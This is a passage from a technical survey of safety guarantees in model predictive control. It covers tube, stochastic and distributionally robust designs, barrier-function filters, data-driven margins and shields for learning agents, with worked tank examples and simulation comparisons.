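The erosion depth depends most on the Lipschitz constant L. It grows very slowly with the length of the run if L is below 1, and exponentially if L is above 1. For the tank without its correction, L is exactly 1 and the depth after 100 steps is 1.75 at the 95% level, so a safe set that extends only 1 from the target is eroded completely. Designers can lower L by building a stabilising law into the plant model, as the paper does in both of its examples. But the input limits in the optimisation then cover only what the controller adds to that law, so the total input needs a separate check.

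Earlier work left open whether the constant L should describe the plant alone or the plant together with its controller. It should describe the plant alone, because the plant and the nominal model receive the same input, so subtracting one trajectory from the other cancels the controller's reaction to the noise. This is convenient, since the constant for the plant and controller together is hard to compute.

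Liu and colleagues simulated a wheeled vehicle for 30 steps and a planar drone for 2,000, each with a safety target of 99.9% and 1,000 runs. Every run was safe. This agrees with the theorem but is a weak test of it, since a controller with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% would have a 37% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure. At the 99.99% level, the guarantee comes from the proof, and the paper shows that the vehicle's problem still has a solution with gaps of reasonable width between the obstacles.

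### When the controller only has an estimate

All these methods require an exact measurement of the state. If the sensors are noisy or incomplete, the controller has to plan from an estimate, and the margin must also cover the estimation error. Suppose the tank's disturbance is Gaussian with the same standard deviation as before, and the level sensor's error is Gaussian with that standard deviation too. A Kalman filter then predicts the next level with a standard deviation of 0.073 instead of 0.058, which raises the one-step 95% margin from 0.095 to 0.121.

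In *Output-Feedback Safe Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems with Chance Constraints*, Zhao, Cai and Yin (2026) bound the risk over a whole run in this setting. Their controller is a safety filter with a barrier function h that is negative outside the safe set.

1. Choose a distance γ such that the estimation error stays below γ throughout the run with probability at least 1 − σ, where σ is here a small probability.
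2. Replace h with a stricter function, which is positive only if every state within γ of the estimate is safe.
3. Apply the barrier condition to the estimate, with a correction for the curvature of h and the random jumps that each new measurement causes in the estimate.

The plant can then become unsafe only if the estimate leaves the stricter safe set or the estimation error exceeds γ. The probability of an unsafe run is at most the sum of the probabilities of these two events.

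The theorem covers linear plants with Gaussian noise and no input limits, and it requires a smooth barrier function that is bounded above. The resulting risk bound can be weak. If the filter lets the expected value of the barrier function decay by a factor α per step, the bound on the estimate's risk over T steps is 1 − α^T even from the safest possible start. For α = 0.99 and 100 steps, this is 63%. A stricter condition on the estimate lowers the bound but makes the filter intervene more often.

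### Stability in expectation, but not always at the target

Stochastic MPC can use the disturbance distribution in its objective as well as in chance constraints. It then minimises the expected cost instead of the cost of the undisturbed trajectory. McAllister and Rawlings prove a stability theorem for nonlinear plants under such a controller. Its policies must satisfy the same hard constraints as the policies of their tightened controller, which minimises a nominal cost. The controller may also have chance constraints on the next step.

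The theorem makes the same assumptions as the theorem for the tightened controller, including that the disturbances are independent, have zero mean and stay within a known bound. It also assumes that the controller uses their exact distribution. Under these conditions, the optimisation always has a solution and the closed loop is stable in expectation.

The proof again compares costs with the shifted policy, but averages them over the disturbances. This gives

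E[V(x+)] ≤ V(x) − ℓ(x, u) + r

where r shrinks to zero with the variance. For additive noise and a quadratic terminal cost, r has a simple form. In the tank it is 0.809s², so the long-run average cost per step is at most 0.809s², the same amount that noise adds under the best unconstrained controller.

Nominal MPC has the same kind of stability for sufficiently small disturbances, and it is also input-to-state stable. Stochastic MPC is not always input-to-state stable, as McAllister and Rawlings show with an example of two tanks. The first tank drains into the second at a rate proportional to the first tank's level, and the constant of proportionality is uncertain by up to 30%. The cost function penalises errors in the second tank's level 200 times as heavily as errors in the first's. The stochastic controller lowers the level in the first tank below its target, because a smaller flow disturbs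 the second tank less. This reduces the expected stage cost but increases the expected distance from the target.

If the disturbance happens to be zero at every step, the controller still lowers the level in the first tank, even when the plant starts exactly at the target. Input-to-state stability would require the plant to stay there. This does not contradict the theorem, because stability in expectation averages over all disturbance sequences and permits a distance from the target that depends on the variance.

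A longer horizon can strengthen the effect. In a second example, raising one state variable reduces how much noise disturbs another, which has a much larger weight in the cost. The expected state goes to the target with a horizon of one step but settles away from it with two or more. As the horizon grows, the distance from the target increases and the expected stage cost falls. When McAllister and Rawlings gave both variables equal weight, the expected state remained in the terminal set.

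This behaviour occurs only in nonlinear plants, which here include linear plants with multiplicative noise. For linear plants with additive noise and quadratic costs, Goulart and Kerrigan proved in 2008 that a suitably designed stochastic controller is input-to-state stable. For nonlinear plants that must stay near a target, McAllister and Rawlings suggest using the distribution only in the constraints and keeping the nominal cost.

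## Guarantees when the description of the uncertainty is wrong or learned from data

Tube controllers need a set that contains every disturbance, and stochastic controllers need a probability distribution of the disturbances. Neither needs an exact model of the plant, but their proofs assume that the description of the uncertainty is exact. Engineers usually estimate this description from a limited number of measurements, so some error is unavoidable.

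McAllister and Rawlings (2023), in *On Using Feedback Control to Contend with Nature's Randomness*, point out that certainty equivalence also keeps an unconstrained linear-quadratic design optimal when the noise covariance is wrong. A designer who underestimates the standard deviation of the tank's noise tenfold still obtains the best control law, but the predicted average cost is too low by a factor of 100.

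Chance constraints are more sensitive to errors in the assumed distribution. Suppose the tank is allowed to overflow in at most 5% of steps and the designer assumes Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The controller then aims for a level of 0.918. If the real standard deviation is 0.1, the tank overflows in 21% of steps. Ning and You (2020) note in *Online Learning Based Risk-Averse Stochastic MPC of Constrained Linear Uncertain Systems* that an estimated distribution always differs from the true one, so a controller that relies on the estimate no longer ensures the stated probability.

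### The distance between two distributions

Proving a guarantee when the assumed distribution is wrong requires a measure of how far it is from the true one. The Wasserstein distance treats probability as mass and measures the smallest average distance the mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose a designer assumes that w is 0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability.

| True distribution | Mass to move | Wasserstein distance |
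|---|---|---|
| 0.15 or −0.15, equally likely | All of it, by 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 with probability 60%, −0.1 with 40% | A tenth, by 0.2 | 0.02 |
| As assumed, but one disturbance in a million is 5 | A millionth, by 5 on average | 0.000005 |

d(P, Q) is the minimum of E|w1 − w2| over all ways of drawing w1 and w2 together such that w1 has distribution P and w2 has distribution Q. If a cost changes by at most L per unit of disturbance, its expected values under P and Q differ by at most L × d(P, Q). The distance is also defined between a continuous distribution and a finite list of samples from it, and it shrinks to zero as the list grows.

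### How much error stochastic MPC tolerates

McAllister and Rawlings, in *On The Inherent Distributional Robustness of Stochastic and Nominal Model Predictive Control*, use this distance to prove that feedback also protects a stochastic controller against errors in its assumed distribution. The controller minimises the expected cost under Q, while the real disturbances follow P. Both distributions are bounded, and disturbances are independent from step to step. The model and costs must be locally Lipschitz, meaning that on any bounded region they change at most in proportion to the change in their arguments. As in the theorem for nominal MPC, the input limits are hard and the state limits are soft. The terminal law must bring the state from anywhere in the terminal set to a point strictly inside that set under every assumed disturbance.

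Under these conditions there is a δ > 0 with the following property. If every real disturbance lies within δ of the assumed set, the optimisation always has a solution, and

E|x(k)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, k) + γ1(average |w| under Q) + γ2(d(P, Q))

The first two terms of the bound account for the starting state and the expected noise, as in stability in expectation. The third accounts for the error in the distribution and shrinks to zero as that error does, so a small error loosens the bound only slightly.

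The condition on δ is separate because a small Wasserstein distance does not rule out large disturbances. In the last row of the table the distance is only 0.000005, yet with probability one a disturbance of 5 eventually occurs and drives the tank out of its feasible set.

The proof again uses the shifted plan. When a real disturbance falls outside the assumed set, the proof compares the plant's next state with the state that the nearest assumed disturbance would have produced. From that second state, the shifted plan would have ended strictly inside the terminal set, with enough slack to absorb a difference of up to δ between the two states. To compare costs, the proof first averages over the assumed distribution Q. Replacing Q with the true distribution P then adds at most a constant times d(P, Q).

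Nominal MPC is the special case in which Q puts all its probability on w = 0. The second term then vanishes and d(P, Q) becomes the average size of the disturbance. A deterministic model is therefore a kind of wrong distribution, and the controller is robust to it for the same reason it is robust to any other.

A more detailed distribution does not always give more tolerance. The tank controller from the first section, with a horizon of two moves, stays feasible for disturbances up to 1. A stochastic version that plans for |w| ≤ 0.1 also stays feasible up to 1, but it accepts starting levels up to 3.42 instead of 3.62. In general, McAllister and Rawlings find that δ can be larger for either controller. They also consider their bounds too conservative for numerical predictions.

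Many stochastic controllers replace the distribution with a finite list of sampled disturbances. The theorem also covers this case, because the replacement is a further error in Q. The optimisation stays feasible if every assumed disturbance lies within δ/2 of a sample and every real disturbance lies within δ/2 of the assumed set. Random sampling can leave large gaps by chance, so it may be better to place the samples deliberately.

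### Planning for the worst distribution

Distributionally robust MPC accounts for possible error in the estimated distribution. It considers an ambiguity set of all distributions within some distance of the estimate, and chooses the policy with the lowest expected cost under the worst distribution in the set. If the distance is zero, it reduces to stochastic MPC.

*Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control* (McAllister and Esfahani, 2025) analyses this design for linear plants with quadratic costs, additive zero-mean disturbances and constraints that must hold for every disturbance in a known bounded set. For a single disturbance, the ambiguity set contains every zero-mean distribution whose standard deviation differs from the estimate by at most ε. If the estimate is 0.05 and ε is 0.02, the controller plans for a standard deviation of 0.07. With a suitable terminal cost and terminal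 set, the long-run average cost stays below a stated bound for every distribution in the ambiguity set.

The same paper also shows that if the terminal cost is the LQR cost, the long-run average cost does not depend on the ambiguity set, so the extra protection does not lower it. For the tank, this average is 0.809s² for every ε, where s is the true standard deviation, because the controller applies the LQR law once the tank is in its terminal set. Any benefit must then come from the approach to the target. The extra protection also makes the optimisation problem harder, usually a semidefinite program instead of a quadratic one. McAllister and Esfahani give an algorithm that takes less than half the time of a leading general-purpose solver.

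The distance should be large enough for the ambiguity set to contain the true distribution with a stated confidence. For a single disturbance between −0.1 and 0.1 and n independent samples, a standard inequality for sampled distributions gives the Wasserstein radius

0.2 × √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

at confidence 1 − δ, where δ is now a small probability. At 95% confidence the radius is 0.027 for 100 samples and 0.0086 for 1,000. The data requirement grows quickly with the number of disturbance components. With six components, halving the radius takes about 64 times as many samples.

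### Learning the noise while the plant runs

A controller with an exact model of the plant can collect its own samples, because each new measurement reveals the last disturbance: w = x+ − x − u. Stamouli, Tsiamis and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Stochastic MPC under Unknown Noise Distribution*, start with the margins of a tube controller and relax them as the estimate of the noise variance improves. If the tank may overflow with probability 5%, the margin for the latest disturbance is the smaller of the known bound, 0.1, and

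4.36 × √(estimated variance + r(t))

The factor 4.36 comes from Chebyshev's inequality, as before. The allowance r(t) covers the estimation error. For a single limit and 95% confidence, it equals 0.01 × √(ln(54t²)/(2t)) after t steps.

If the real standard deviation is 0.01, far below the bound, the margin stays at 0.1 for about 5,900 steps, falls to 0.064 after 100,000 and approaches 0.044. The method adds a further 0.062 to cover the earlier disturbances, for which it still assumes the worst case. If the disturbance is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, the margin never shrinks, because 4.36 standard deviations exceed the bound.

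The 95% confidence applies to all time steps together. An earlier method gave its guarantee for each step separately, so the probability that it held at every step fell as the run went on. The proof by Stamouli and colleagues requires the disturbances to be independent, with an unchanging distribution and a known bound, and the linear model to be exact.

Learning can also undermine recursive feasibility, because a plan that satisfied an earlier margin may violate a wider one learned later. Stamouli and colleagues avoid this by only ever loosening the constraints. Ning and You allow the distribution to change over time and use an update rule that keeps the optimisation feasible. Their constraint also accounts for the size of violations, by requiring the average outcome in the worst 5% of cases to respect the limit. For the uniform disturbance, the worst 5% of values start at 0.09 and average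 0.095. If the distribution were known, the controller would therefore aim for 0.905 instead of 0.91.

### Bounds from a list of samples

A simpler approach is to take the largest disturbance on record as the bound. If all orderings of the n recorded disturbances and the next one are equally likely, a property called exchangeability, the next one is the largest with probability 1/(n + 1). A record of 19 disturbances therefore gives a bound that holds for the next one with probability 95%. This is the simplest case of conformal prediction, which turns past prediction errors into a bound on the next error without assuming a particular distribution.

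That 95% is an average over all the records the engineer might have collected. A record may happen to contain only small disturbances, and the controller then uses the same poor bound at every step. With 19 independent samples, 38% of records give a bound that the next disturbance exceeds with a probability above 5%. Reducing that share to one record in 1,000 requires 0.95^n ≤ 0.001, or 135 samples. The confidence level, 99.9% here, is the probability of collecting a record whose bound will be exceeded with a probability of at most 5% at each step when the plant later operates.

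Scenario optimisation extends this reasoning to designs with several adjustable parameters. The design must work for every sampled disturbance, and a design with more parameters needs more samples because it can fit the sample more closely. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, apply the method to control barrier functions. If the barrier function depends linearly on m coefficients, it is enough to have

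n ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m)

samples. With confidence 1 − δ, a plant that starts anywhere in the certified set then stays there for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^k. A fourth-degree polynomial in two state variables has 15 coefficients, so ε = 0.01 at 99.9% confidence takes 4,382 samples. This guarantees 95% safety over five steps. The same level over 1,000 steps would take about 850,000 samples.

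A second bound in the paper uses the VC dimension, which measures how flexibly a family of functions can fit data. This bound also covers barrier functions that are not linear in their coefficients, but it needs about 66,000 samples for the same ε and confidence, and its guarantee holds for only one step from one state chosen in advance.

Both proofs assume independent samples and an exactly known model of the plant. Wu and colleagues also warn of a gap in some earlier work, which takes an inequality that holds only for a fixed barrier function and applies it to one the designer chose using the data. Choosing this way favours functions that happen to fit the sample, so a valid bound must hold for all candidate functions at once.

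In the first example, a barrier function that had to hold for every possible disturbance certified 45% of the safe set, and only with an eighth-degree polynomial. The sampled version certified 65% with ε = 0.01, but in a model of a jet engine it certified no states, even with ε = 0.99. A barrier function that only had to meet its condition on average worked there, but its guarantee covers one step at a time.

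### When the controller changes its own data

All these methods assume that future disturbances resemble the recorded ones. A new controller can make this assumption false by moving the system into states where the disturbances are different. Suppose the tank's inflow becomes turbulent when the tank is nearly full, so that disturbances reach 0.05 when the level is below 0.8 and 0.15 when it is above. An engineer collects data with a cautious controller that keeps the level below 0.8, and correctly finds a bound of 0.05 for those levels. The new controller uses this bound to run the tank at 0.95, where disturbances of 0.15 make it overflow.

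Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, call the difficulty circular. The safety margin influences the input, and the input influences the prediction error, which determines how large the margin should have been. This breaks the exchangeability that conformal prediction needs. Extensions of conformal prediction can allow for the resulting distribution shift under further regularity assumptions. In one of these extensions, the designer collects a large new set of independent trajectories at each controller update.

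The problem disappears if the disturbance does not depend on the state or the input, which is why the independence assumption matters so much in the guarantees of Stamouli and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues.

### Testing a margin during operation

Trakas and colleagues test the margin on the running plant, so they do not need representative past data. Their safety filter uses a barrier function h and requires the predicted value of h to exceed the usual threshold by a margin c. After each step, the filter compares the predicted h with the actual one and counts an exceedance if h fell short of its prediction by more than c.

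The null hypothesis of the test is that c is inadequate, meaning that the probability of an exceedance is at least α at every step. A running score, called an e-value, measures the evidence against this hypothesis.

1. Set the score to 1.
2. After a step without an exceedance, multiply it by 1 + λα.
3. After an exceedance, multiply it by 1 − λ(1 − α).
4. Certify the margin if the score reaches 1/δ.

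The number λ determines how much each step changes the score. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, a step without an exceedance multiplies the score by 1.05, and a step with one multiplies it by 0.55. For δ = 0.05 the score must reach 20, which takes 62 steps in a row without an exceedance. If one exceedance occurs, 12 more steps without an exceedance are needed.

If the margin is inadequate, the expected factor at each step is at most 1. The score is then a supermartingale, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The controller can therefore check the score after every step and stop the test at any time. The steps need not be independent, and the controller may change during the test. Several margins can share one δ, because evidence for one margin is at least as strong for every larger one.

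A certificate shows only that the risk was below α at some point during the test. Two assumptions allow a guarantee for later steps. First, the designer knows a large fallback margin that no prediction error exceeds and that always leaves an admissible input. Second, the designer knows a bound on how fast the risk can rise as the state, the input and the disturbance distribution change. The controller uses a certified margin only while this bound ensures that the risk is below a second limit, α0. The risk then stays within α0 at every step with probability at least 1 − δ.

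The table compares the data each method needs to certify a risk of at most 5% at the next step. The confidence is 99.9%, except for conformal prediction, whose guarantee holds only on average over data sets.

| Method | Data needed | Assumption that carries the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | 19 samples | Past and future errors are exchangeable |
| Largest of n samples | 135 samples | Independent samples from the distribution that will act on the plant |
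| Barrier function with 15 coefficients | 877 samples | The same, and an exact model of the plant |
| E-value test with λ = 1 | 142 steps without an exceedance | A safe fallback margin and a known limit on how fast the risk can rise |

Trakas and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot in a maze with a risk limit of α0 = 30%. In 200 runs per setting, their controller never used a margin whose risk exceeded the limit. Two methods that adapt the margin to the observed error rate, one of them a form of conformal prediction, exceeded the limit at least once in 99.5% and 65.5% of runs. Those methods are designed to achieve the right error rate on average over time, and they do not guarantee that the risk stays within the limit throughout a run.

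The usefulness of the certificates depended largely on how tight the known limit on the rise in risk was. In one setting, a crude limit left the average margin at 97% of the fallback, while a limit adapted to the shape of the obstacles reduced it to 52% and let the robot finish in 51.3 seconds instead of 54.4. At this risk level (δ = 0.2), the guarantee for a whole run is weak, because the upper bound on the probability of leaving the safe set reaches 100% within five steps of the earliest possible certificate.

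### Learned models of the plant

Measurements alone cannot bound a learned model's error at states the plant has not yet visited, because a function can take any value between two measured points. Every guarantee therefore needs an assumption about how smooth the unknown part of the dynamics is.

Suppose the tank has an unknown inflow g(x) that depends on the level, so that x+ = x + g(x) + u. An engineer measures g exactly at levels 0.2 apart and assumes that it changes by at most 0.5 per unit of level. No level is more than 0.1 from a measured one, so if this assumption is right, the nearest measurement is wrong by at most 0.05. A tube controller can then treat the error as a disturbance with |w| ≤ 0.05 and keep its guarantees. If g can change by 5 per unit, the error may reach 0.5. The measurements could be the same in both cases, so the engineer cannot use them to determine which smoothness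 constant is right.

Gaussian processes express the smoothness assumption as a probability distribution. The designer assumes that the values of g at different levels are jointly Gaussian, with a correlation that falls as the levels move apart. The measurements then yield a prediction for every level and an error estimate that grows with the distance from the data. Ning and You cite MPC designs from 2017 and 2018 that use such models and their error bounds. Trakas and colleagues note that these methods rely on a well-calibrated model. If the real function varies faster than the assumed correlation allows, the error estimates are too small and the margins based on them fail.

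A neural network usually comes without an error bound, so a guarantee has to rest on something else. Ning and You describe a 2013 design by Aswani and colleagues in which a learned model improves performance and an approximate model with known error bounds determines the tightened constraints. A bad prediction from the learned model can then worsen performance, but it cannot make the plant break its limits as long as the bounds on the approximate model hold. The design works with any learned model, including a neural network, but it still needs a trustworthy error bound, and the learned model cannot make the constraints less cautious.

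### Shields for learning agents

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, often without a model that could support a proof. A shield is a safety filter for such an agent, based on a simplified model with finitely many states. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) built deterministic and probabilistic shields for simulated cars.

The deterministic shield models driving as a game against the other road users. It permits an action only if the car can avoid a collision from then on, whatever the model allows the others to do. To allow for the errors of a coarse model, Cano Córdoba overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking power. At a simulated intersection, the shield prevented collisions in every tested scenario, even when its observations of the other car were up to 1.5 seconds old.

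Longer delays made the shield brake earlier and raised the time needed to compute it from 1.5 to 167 seconds. In a simpler test, where a robot collected treasures on a grid, a three-step delay cut the score from 50 to 30. In the driving tests, rounding positions and speeds occasionally left the car in a state for which the shield had no safe action. No violation followed, but the guarantee does not cover such states.

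The probabilistic shield replaces the worst case with a model of how likely each movement is. It protects pedestrians in a car park from a car driven by a reinforcement-learning agent. The shield allows an action if its probability of avoiding a collision over a set number of steps is at least λ times the best probability that any action could achieve. The threshold is relative, so with λ = 0.9, if the best action has only a 50% probability of avoiding a collision, the shield also allows one with 45%. With a single pedestrian, the rule always allows at least one action. With several pedestrians, each has a separate shield, and in theory one could allow only braking while another allows only acceleration. Cano Córdoba never saw this in the experiments.

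The probabilities come from data and assumptions. Cano Córdoba estimated the probabilities of the car's responses from their frequencies in repeated runs of a detailed vehicle model. With 100 runs per combination of speed and pedal position, a response with a true probability of 1% has a 37% chance of never appearing in the data. If it never appears, the shield treats it as impossible.

The thesis tested the two shields in different simulators and traffic situations, so its results do not show which is safer. But the shields fail under different errors. The deterministic shield's pedestrian test assumes that a person moves at most 2 metres per second, so the guarantee does not cover a child running at 3 metres per second. The probabilistic shield allows for such speeds, but its model assumes that pedestrians choose a new random direction at every step. It therefore treats a child running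 steadily towards the car's path as equally likely to turn back or keep going.

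## Simulation comparisons

The theorems so far give nominal, tightened and stochastic MPC similar kinds of stability, and the theorems' bounds are usually too loose to predict which controller will perform best on a particular plant. Simulation allows a more direct comparison because researchers can run all the controllers on the same plant against the same disturbances.

### Three controllers on the same plant

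McAllister and Rawlings compared the three designs on two small plants. The first is the pair of tanks in which stochastic MPC lowers the first tank's level below its target. In units where the target level is 1, the first tank drains at a rate of 1 + w times its level, where w is 0.3 or −0.3 with probability 35% each, and zero otherwise. The controllers plan three steps ahead.

The disturbance to the flow is w times the level, so lowering the level from 1 to 0.8 makes the disturbance 20% smaller. The lower level adds only 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004 to the cost of each step, whereas the squared error in the second tank has a weight of 20. Stochastic MPC therefore ends with a lower expected stage cost than nominal MPC, but it ends further from the target on average. Tightened MPC follows the same trajectory as nominal MPC.

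McAllister and Rawlings simulated all 27 possible disturbance sequences over three steps, so their expected values have no sampling error. Messerer and colleagues did the same with all 1,024 sequences in their test of the fourth-order theorem. But McAllister and Rawlings's simulation is short, and they could only presume that the expected distance had levelled off by the end.

The second plant is the linear one with a limit on its first state:

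x1+ = x1 + 0.1x2 + 5u + w

x2+ = −0.1x1 + 0.95x2 + 0.1u

The limits are |u| ≤ 1 and |x1| ≤ 1, and the cost weights x2² ten times as heavily as x1².

McAllister and Rawlings simulated this plant with 30 random disturbance sequences. Nominal MPC moves x1 exactly to its limit, so an outward disturbance of 0.05, which has a 35% probability, then causes a violation. Tightened and stochastic MPC leave a margin and stay within the limit. From the second step onwards, the three controllers perform almost equally well because they all apply the LQR law near the target.

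The cost difference at the first step depends on the penalty for a violation. McAllister and Rawlings use a penalty of 100 per unit of x1 beyond the limit, so a violation of 0.05 adds 5 to the cost and the expected cost rises by 1.75. A penalty of 1,000 per unit would make this difference ten times as large without changing the nominal controller's behaviour.

Both examples are consistent with the conjecture that the long-run expected stage cost under stochastic MPC is never higher than under nominal MPC. McAllister and Rawlings could neither prove nor disprove this conjecture.

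### A pendulum with the wrong model

Kuntz and Rawlings tested nominal MPC against model errors instead of random noise. A motor has to swing a pendulum from hanging to upright, where the angle is zero:

angular acceleration = sin(angle) − d × speed + k × u, with |u| ≤ 1

The controller's model omits air resistance (d = 0) and sets the motor gain k to 5. It also treats the angle and speed as changing at a constant rate during each 0.1-second step, which adds a discretisation error to every run.

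| Error in the model | True values tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing air resistance | d = 1, 4, 9 | The controller copes with the error |
| Motor stronger than assumed | k = 8, 11, 14 | Severe oscillation at the highest gain |
| Motor weaker than assumed | k = 3, 2, 1 | At k = 1 the motor cannot overcome gravity |
| Extreme errors | d = 25, k = 25 or k = −1 | The controller fails |

The theorem on convergence despite a wrong model guarantees only that the controller tolerates some model error. These runs suggest that it tolerates a lot for this pendulum, since it still worked when the motor was more than twice as strong as assumed.

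Each setting had one run, starting from rest in the hanging position. There is no random noise, so repeating a run would give the same result, but other starting states might give different ones. The simulations last only five seconds. With d = 25, air resistance keeps the pendulum below 0.2 radians per second, so it can cover at most 1 of the 3.14 radians to the top in that time. A run this short cannot show whether the loop is unstable or just very slow.

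### Vehicles

*Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with Gaussian Mixture Uncertainty Propagation* (Prattis, Laurenti and Dabiri, 2026) compares four controllers on a simulated wheeled robot that has to get as close as possible to a line without crossing it. The four are nominal MPC, a stochastic controller that treats the predicted state as Gaussian, one that plans for 20 sampled disturbance sequences, and the paper's own design, which represents the predicted state by a mixture of Gaussian distributions.

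Every controller ran with the same 20 noise sequences, first with Gaussian noise and then with noise whose distribution has two peaks. The two-peaked noise pushes the robot about 0.1 towards the line 80% of the time and about 0.4 away from it 20% of the time. In the table, the violation is the furthest the robot went past the line in a run, averaged over the runs. The cost is averaged over the runs without a violation, and a dash means that every run had one.

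| Noise | Controller | Cost | Violation | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Nominal | – | 0.06 | 6 ms |
| Gaussian | Gaussian prediction | 79.9 | 0 | 15 ms |
| Gaussian | 20 samples | 80.8 | 0.10 | 550 ms |
| Gaussian | Mixture | 80.0 | 0 | 86 ms |
| Two-peaked | Nominal | – | 0.16 | 7 ms |
| Two-peaked | Gaussian prediction | 92.0 | 0 | 27 ms |
| Two-peaked | 20 samples | – | 0.16 | 665 ms |
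| Two-peaked | Mixture | 86.8 | 0.07 | 483 ms |

Nominal MPC crossed the line in every run. The optimal position is on the line, so the controller overshoots for the same reason as in the example of the tank that should be kept as full as possible.

Under Gaussian noise, the simple Gaussian prediction performed as well as the mixture and took about a sixth of the computing time. Under two-peaked noise, the Gaussian prediction was too cautious. That noise has a standard deviation of 0.20, so a Gaussian calculation gives a one-step margin of 0.47 for 99% safety, although 0.17 would be enough. The mixture controller went closer to the line and had a lower cost, but it crossed the line in some runs. Prattis and colleagues suggest this happened because their guarantee covers each plan but not the loop that keeps replanning, and because they approximated the distribution with only three points.

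Leaving failed runs out of the average cost can make a controller that sometimes fails, such as the mixture controller here, look better than it is. Computing time is also a problem, because the robot needs a new input every 300 milliseconds. On the test processor, the sampling controller always exceeded that limit, and the mixture controller exceeded it under two-peaked noise.

The ranking was different on a second plant, where the controllers had to avoid two obstacles. Under Gaussian noise, the controller with the Gaussian prediction took a long detour and had a cost of 46.6, compared with 29.6 for the mixture controller. Under two-peaked noise, only the mixture controller avoided all violations.

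A longer horizon can help more than modeling the uncertainty. *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (2026) compares deterministic controllers with versions that keep wider safety distances because the movements of other vehicles are uncertain.

| Horizon | Controller | Collision rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps | Deterministic | 1% | 1,590 |
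| 4 steps | With uncertainty | 0% | 1,259 |
| 5 steps | Deterministic | 0% | 448 |
| 5 steps | With uncertainty | 0% | 754 |

With four steps, the wider distances prevented the collisions and lowered the cost, which includes a large penalty for collisions. With five steps, the deterministic controller already avoided collisions, so the wider distances only raised the cost.

Tightened constraints need not add much computing time. In the racing simulations of *Dynamic Constraint Tightening for Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Racing via Contraction Analysis* (2026), model errors often made the car unstable under nominal MPC, while the tightened controller avoided skids or recovered from them. Tightening raised the median solving time of 1.9 milliseconds by about 25%. The slowest 1% of solutions were faster with tightening, because the nominal optimiser often had numerical problems at the limits.

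### Chemical reactors

*A Stochastic Tube-Based MPC Framework with Hard Input Constraints* (Karam, Tacchi-Bénard and Fiacchini, 2026) compares three stochastic controllers that regulate the concentrations of two substances in a linearised model of a stirred reactor by changing the dilution rate. The noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.003, and the state may violate its limits with a probability of up to 20%. Two controllers use a correction gain fixed in advance, one with refined margins and the other with more cautious ones. The third optimises its corrections at every step. The table gives the average cost over 1,000 runs.

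| State limits | Fixed gain, refined margins | Fixed gain, cautious margins | Corrections optimised online |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 77.1 | 79.2 | 67.0 |
| Three | 77.1 | 79.2 | 88.8 |
| Five | 77.1 | 79.2 | No solution |
| One, stricter | 114.0 | No solution | 57.5 |

Online optimisation gives the lowest cost with only one limit. With several limits, it divides the permitted 20% risk equally between them, which leaves 6.7% for each of three limits and 4% for each of five. As limits are added, it becomes steadily more cautious until it can't find a plan. The fixed-gain controllers instead use one region that contains the whole error with 80% probability, so extra limits do not reduce the risk allowed for each. They need less than 2 milliseconds per step, compared with 52 to 146 for online optimisation. Karam and colleagues expect only the online method to remain feasible under stronger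 noise.

A tube controller can also break safety limits in simulation, despite its margins. *On the Practical Design of Tube-Enhanced Multi-Stage Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2022) simulated 100 batches of an industrial polymerisation process. The tube controller broke safety limits in 14 batches, although its constraints were very strict, and its batches took an hour longer on average than those of the other two designs. A tube that contained every possible trajectory would have prevented these violations, so some assumption behind the tube must have failed. A controller that combined a tube with a scenario tree had no violations and needed less than a second of computing time on average.

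Other studies compare MPC with the simpler controllers it might replace. *Real-time nonlinear model predictive control framework for event-triggered switching* (2026) compares it with proportional–integral–derivative (PID) control, which reacts to measured errors without predicting the future. On a simulated polymerisation reactor, MPC completed batches in 3.8 to 3.9 hours, while PID took 4.1 to 5.6. MPC's constraint satisfaction rate was between 90% and nearly 100%, depending on the scenario, compared with 17% to 72% for PID. But MPC targeted the reactor's exact temperature limit, and prediction errors made that constraint switch repeatedly between active and inactive.

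### Noise that matches the controller's assumptions

Most simulations draw the noise from the distribution that the stochastic controller was given. Mesbah, Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky (2017), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, simulated a mass on a spring 1,000 times to compare the actual rate of violations with the permitted rate. They drew the noise from the same truncated Gaussian distribution they had used to calculate the margins. Such a test can reveal an error in the calculation or an overly cautious margin, but it can't reveal that the distribution itself is wrong.

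The same applies to models of other people's behaviour. *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) simulates a car that may cross ahead of a human driver. A robust controller never crosses first and never violates a constraint. Controllers that accept a small risk sometimes cross first, and their collision rate stays below the permitted 5%. The study deliberately gives these controllers a correct model of the driver, so it does not test them with a driver who behaves differently from that model.

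McAllister and Rawlings acknowledge the same limitation in their own comparison, noting that stochastic MPC may perform worse in practice, where nobody knows the exact distribution.

### Tuning and the choice of measure

An unfavourable setting, such as a short horizon, can make a controller look worse than it is. In the simulated tumour treatment of *On the use of supervised clustering in stochastic NMPC design* (2018), nominal MPC violated constraints in 15% of scenarios and had a higher cost than stochastic MPC. The paper notes that a longer horizon could have led the nominal controller to the same strategy as the stochastic one. The stochastic controller took 40% more computing time on average, so a fair test might have let the nominal controller use that much extra time for a longer horizon.

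A cost comparison also means little if one controller violates constraints more often than another. *Stochastic MPC with Online-optimized Policies and Closed-loop Guarantees* (2025) tested several stochastic controllers on 5,000 disturbance sequences. One achieved a low cost, but the paper dismisses this result as meaningless because the controller violated the constraints far more often than permitted.

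If a comparison uses only starting states that every controller accepts, it leaves out cases in which nominal MPC can start safely from further away than a robust controller.

### Rare failures

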